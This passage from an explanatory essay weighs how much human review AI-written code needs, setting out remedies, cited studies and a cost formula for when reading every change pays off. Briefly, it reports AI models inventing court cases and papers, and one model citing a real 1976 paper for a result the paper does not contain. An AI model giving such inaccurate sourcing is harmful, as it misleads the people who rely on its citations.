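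**Reading the evidence first** is quicker. The reviewer reads the request and the criteria, then the saved output for each criterion, and only then the verdict. The closest test is in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to check that the claim meets a list of requirements. An assistant that cited passages in the documents made people 6% more accurate and over 25% faster. The study didn't compare reading orders, so it is better evidence for pointing reviewers to evidence than for hiding the verdict.

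A 25% saving would cut the 250 hours in the example to about 188, but the team would still have to choose what to read.

**Smaller changes** should be easier to understand, and the respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* paid particular attention to size. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for others. Size may also partly explain why studies disagree. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, while He and colleagues found no difference after accounting for size, author and month.

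Smaller changes won't solve everything. Even with the same adjustments, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Splitting one change into five can also hide a fault in how the parts work together, so someone still has to review the whole change.

**Turning repeated findings into fixed checks** is the only remedy of these that permanently removes work. If reviewers keep finding date functions that accept the nonexistent date 29/02/2100, someone can add it to the tests, and no reviewer has to look for the fault again. Danjou wants teams to make their fixed checks far stronger, but thinks a generated test that nobody understands is worse than no test.

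A fixed check can catch the nonexistent court cases, because a program can look up each citation. But the program would miss a real source that doesn't support the claim. After Google trained its model to search the web, the model mostly stopped inventing papers, but it still cited a real 1976 paper for a result that isn't in it. A person could use the time saved on lookups to read the cited passages.

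Where a fixed check isn't possible, a narrower AI review can still reduce how much people have to read. According to AAIF, the software company Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Its AI reviewer looks only for reliability risks, tries to confirm each one and points to the line responsible. AAIF gives no error rates for the reviewer.

### When people should read everything

In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley describes a June 2026 paper by the software researcher Martin Monperrus, who argues that coding agents are now good enough that people no longer need to inspect code before it is merged. Crosley agrees that agents can take over the line-by-line search for defects, but doesn't think review itself has become unnecessary.

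The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a position between the two. It prefers to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, would catch it, because it considers "did a human read the code?" an imprecise question (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic sells the agent, but the team's preferred question is still useful. The answer depends heavily on how much harm an error would do.

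Let *R* be the cost of reviewing one change, *w* the share of changes that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches and *L* the loss from each wrong change that gets through. Reading a change is worthwhile on average if:

*L* > *R* / (*wc*)

At an invented $100 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $25. With the rates from the example, the thresholds are:

| Changes to read | Share wrong | Worth reading if an error costs more than |
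|---|---|---|
| The riskiest 200 | 15% | $278 |
| All 1,000, on average | 5% | $833 |
| The other 800 | 2.5% | $1,667 |
| Everything that one reviewer has already approved | 2.1% | $2,021 |

If an error costs $50, as in the earlier examples, none of this reading pays for itself. At $500, the team should read only the riskiest 200. At $5,000, it should read everything, and a second reader is worthwhile too. The last row assumes the second reader catches 60% of the faults the first missed. The real rate is probably lower, because people also tend to miss the same difficult faults.

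Some errors are too serious for this kind of average, such as deleting customers' only copy of their data or ruling against someone who doesn't owe the money. The case for reading everything is strongest for these errors, particularly if nobody can undo the damage. Reading everything may not take long. The date function is only a few lines, so two people can read it and its tests in minutes.

Another reason to read all the code is that someone will have to maintain it. In *thoughts on starting new projects with llm agents*, a programmer gives this reason for fully reviewing nearly all the code in a project he expects to maintain for a long time. The reader learns something even from a correct change, and the formula leaves out this benefit.

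Full review works only if one named person is responsible for each approval and has the time and authority to refuse it. He and his colleagues recommend planning review capacity along with output, setting targets for how much code people review and how closely, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. When high-risk changes arrive faster than people can review them, the team should slow the implementer down. Reviewers could keep up by spending less time on each change, but they would probably catch fewer errors.
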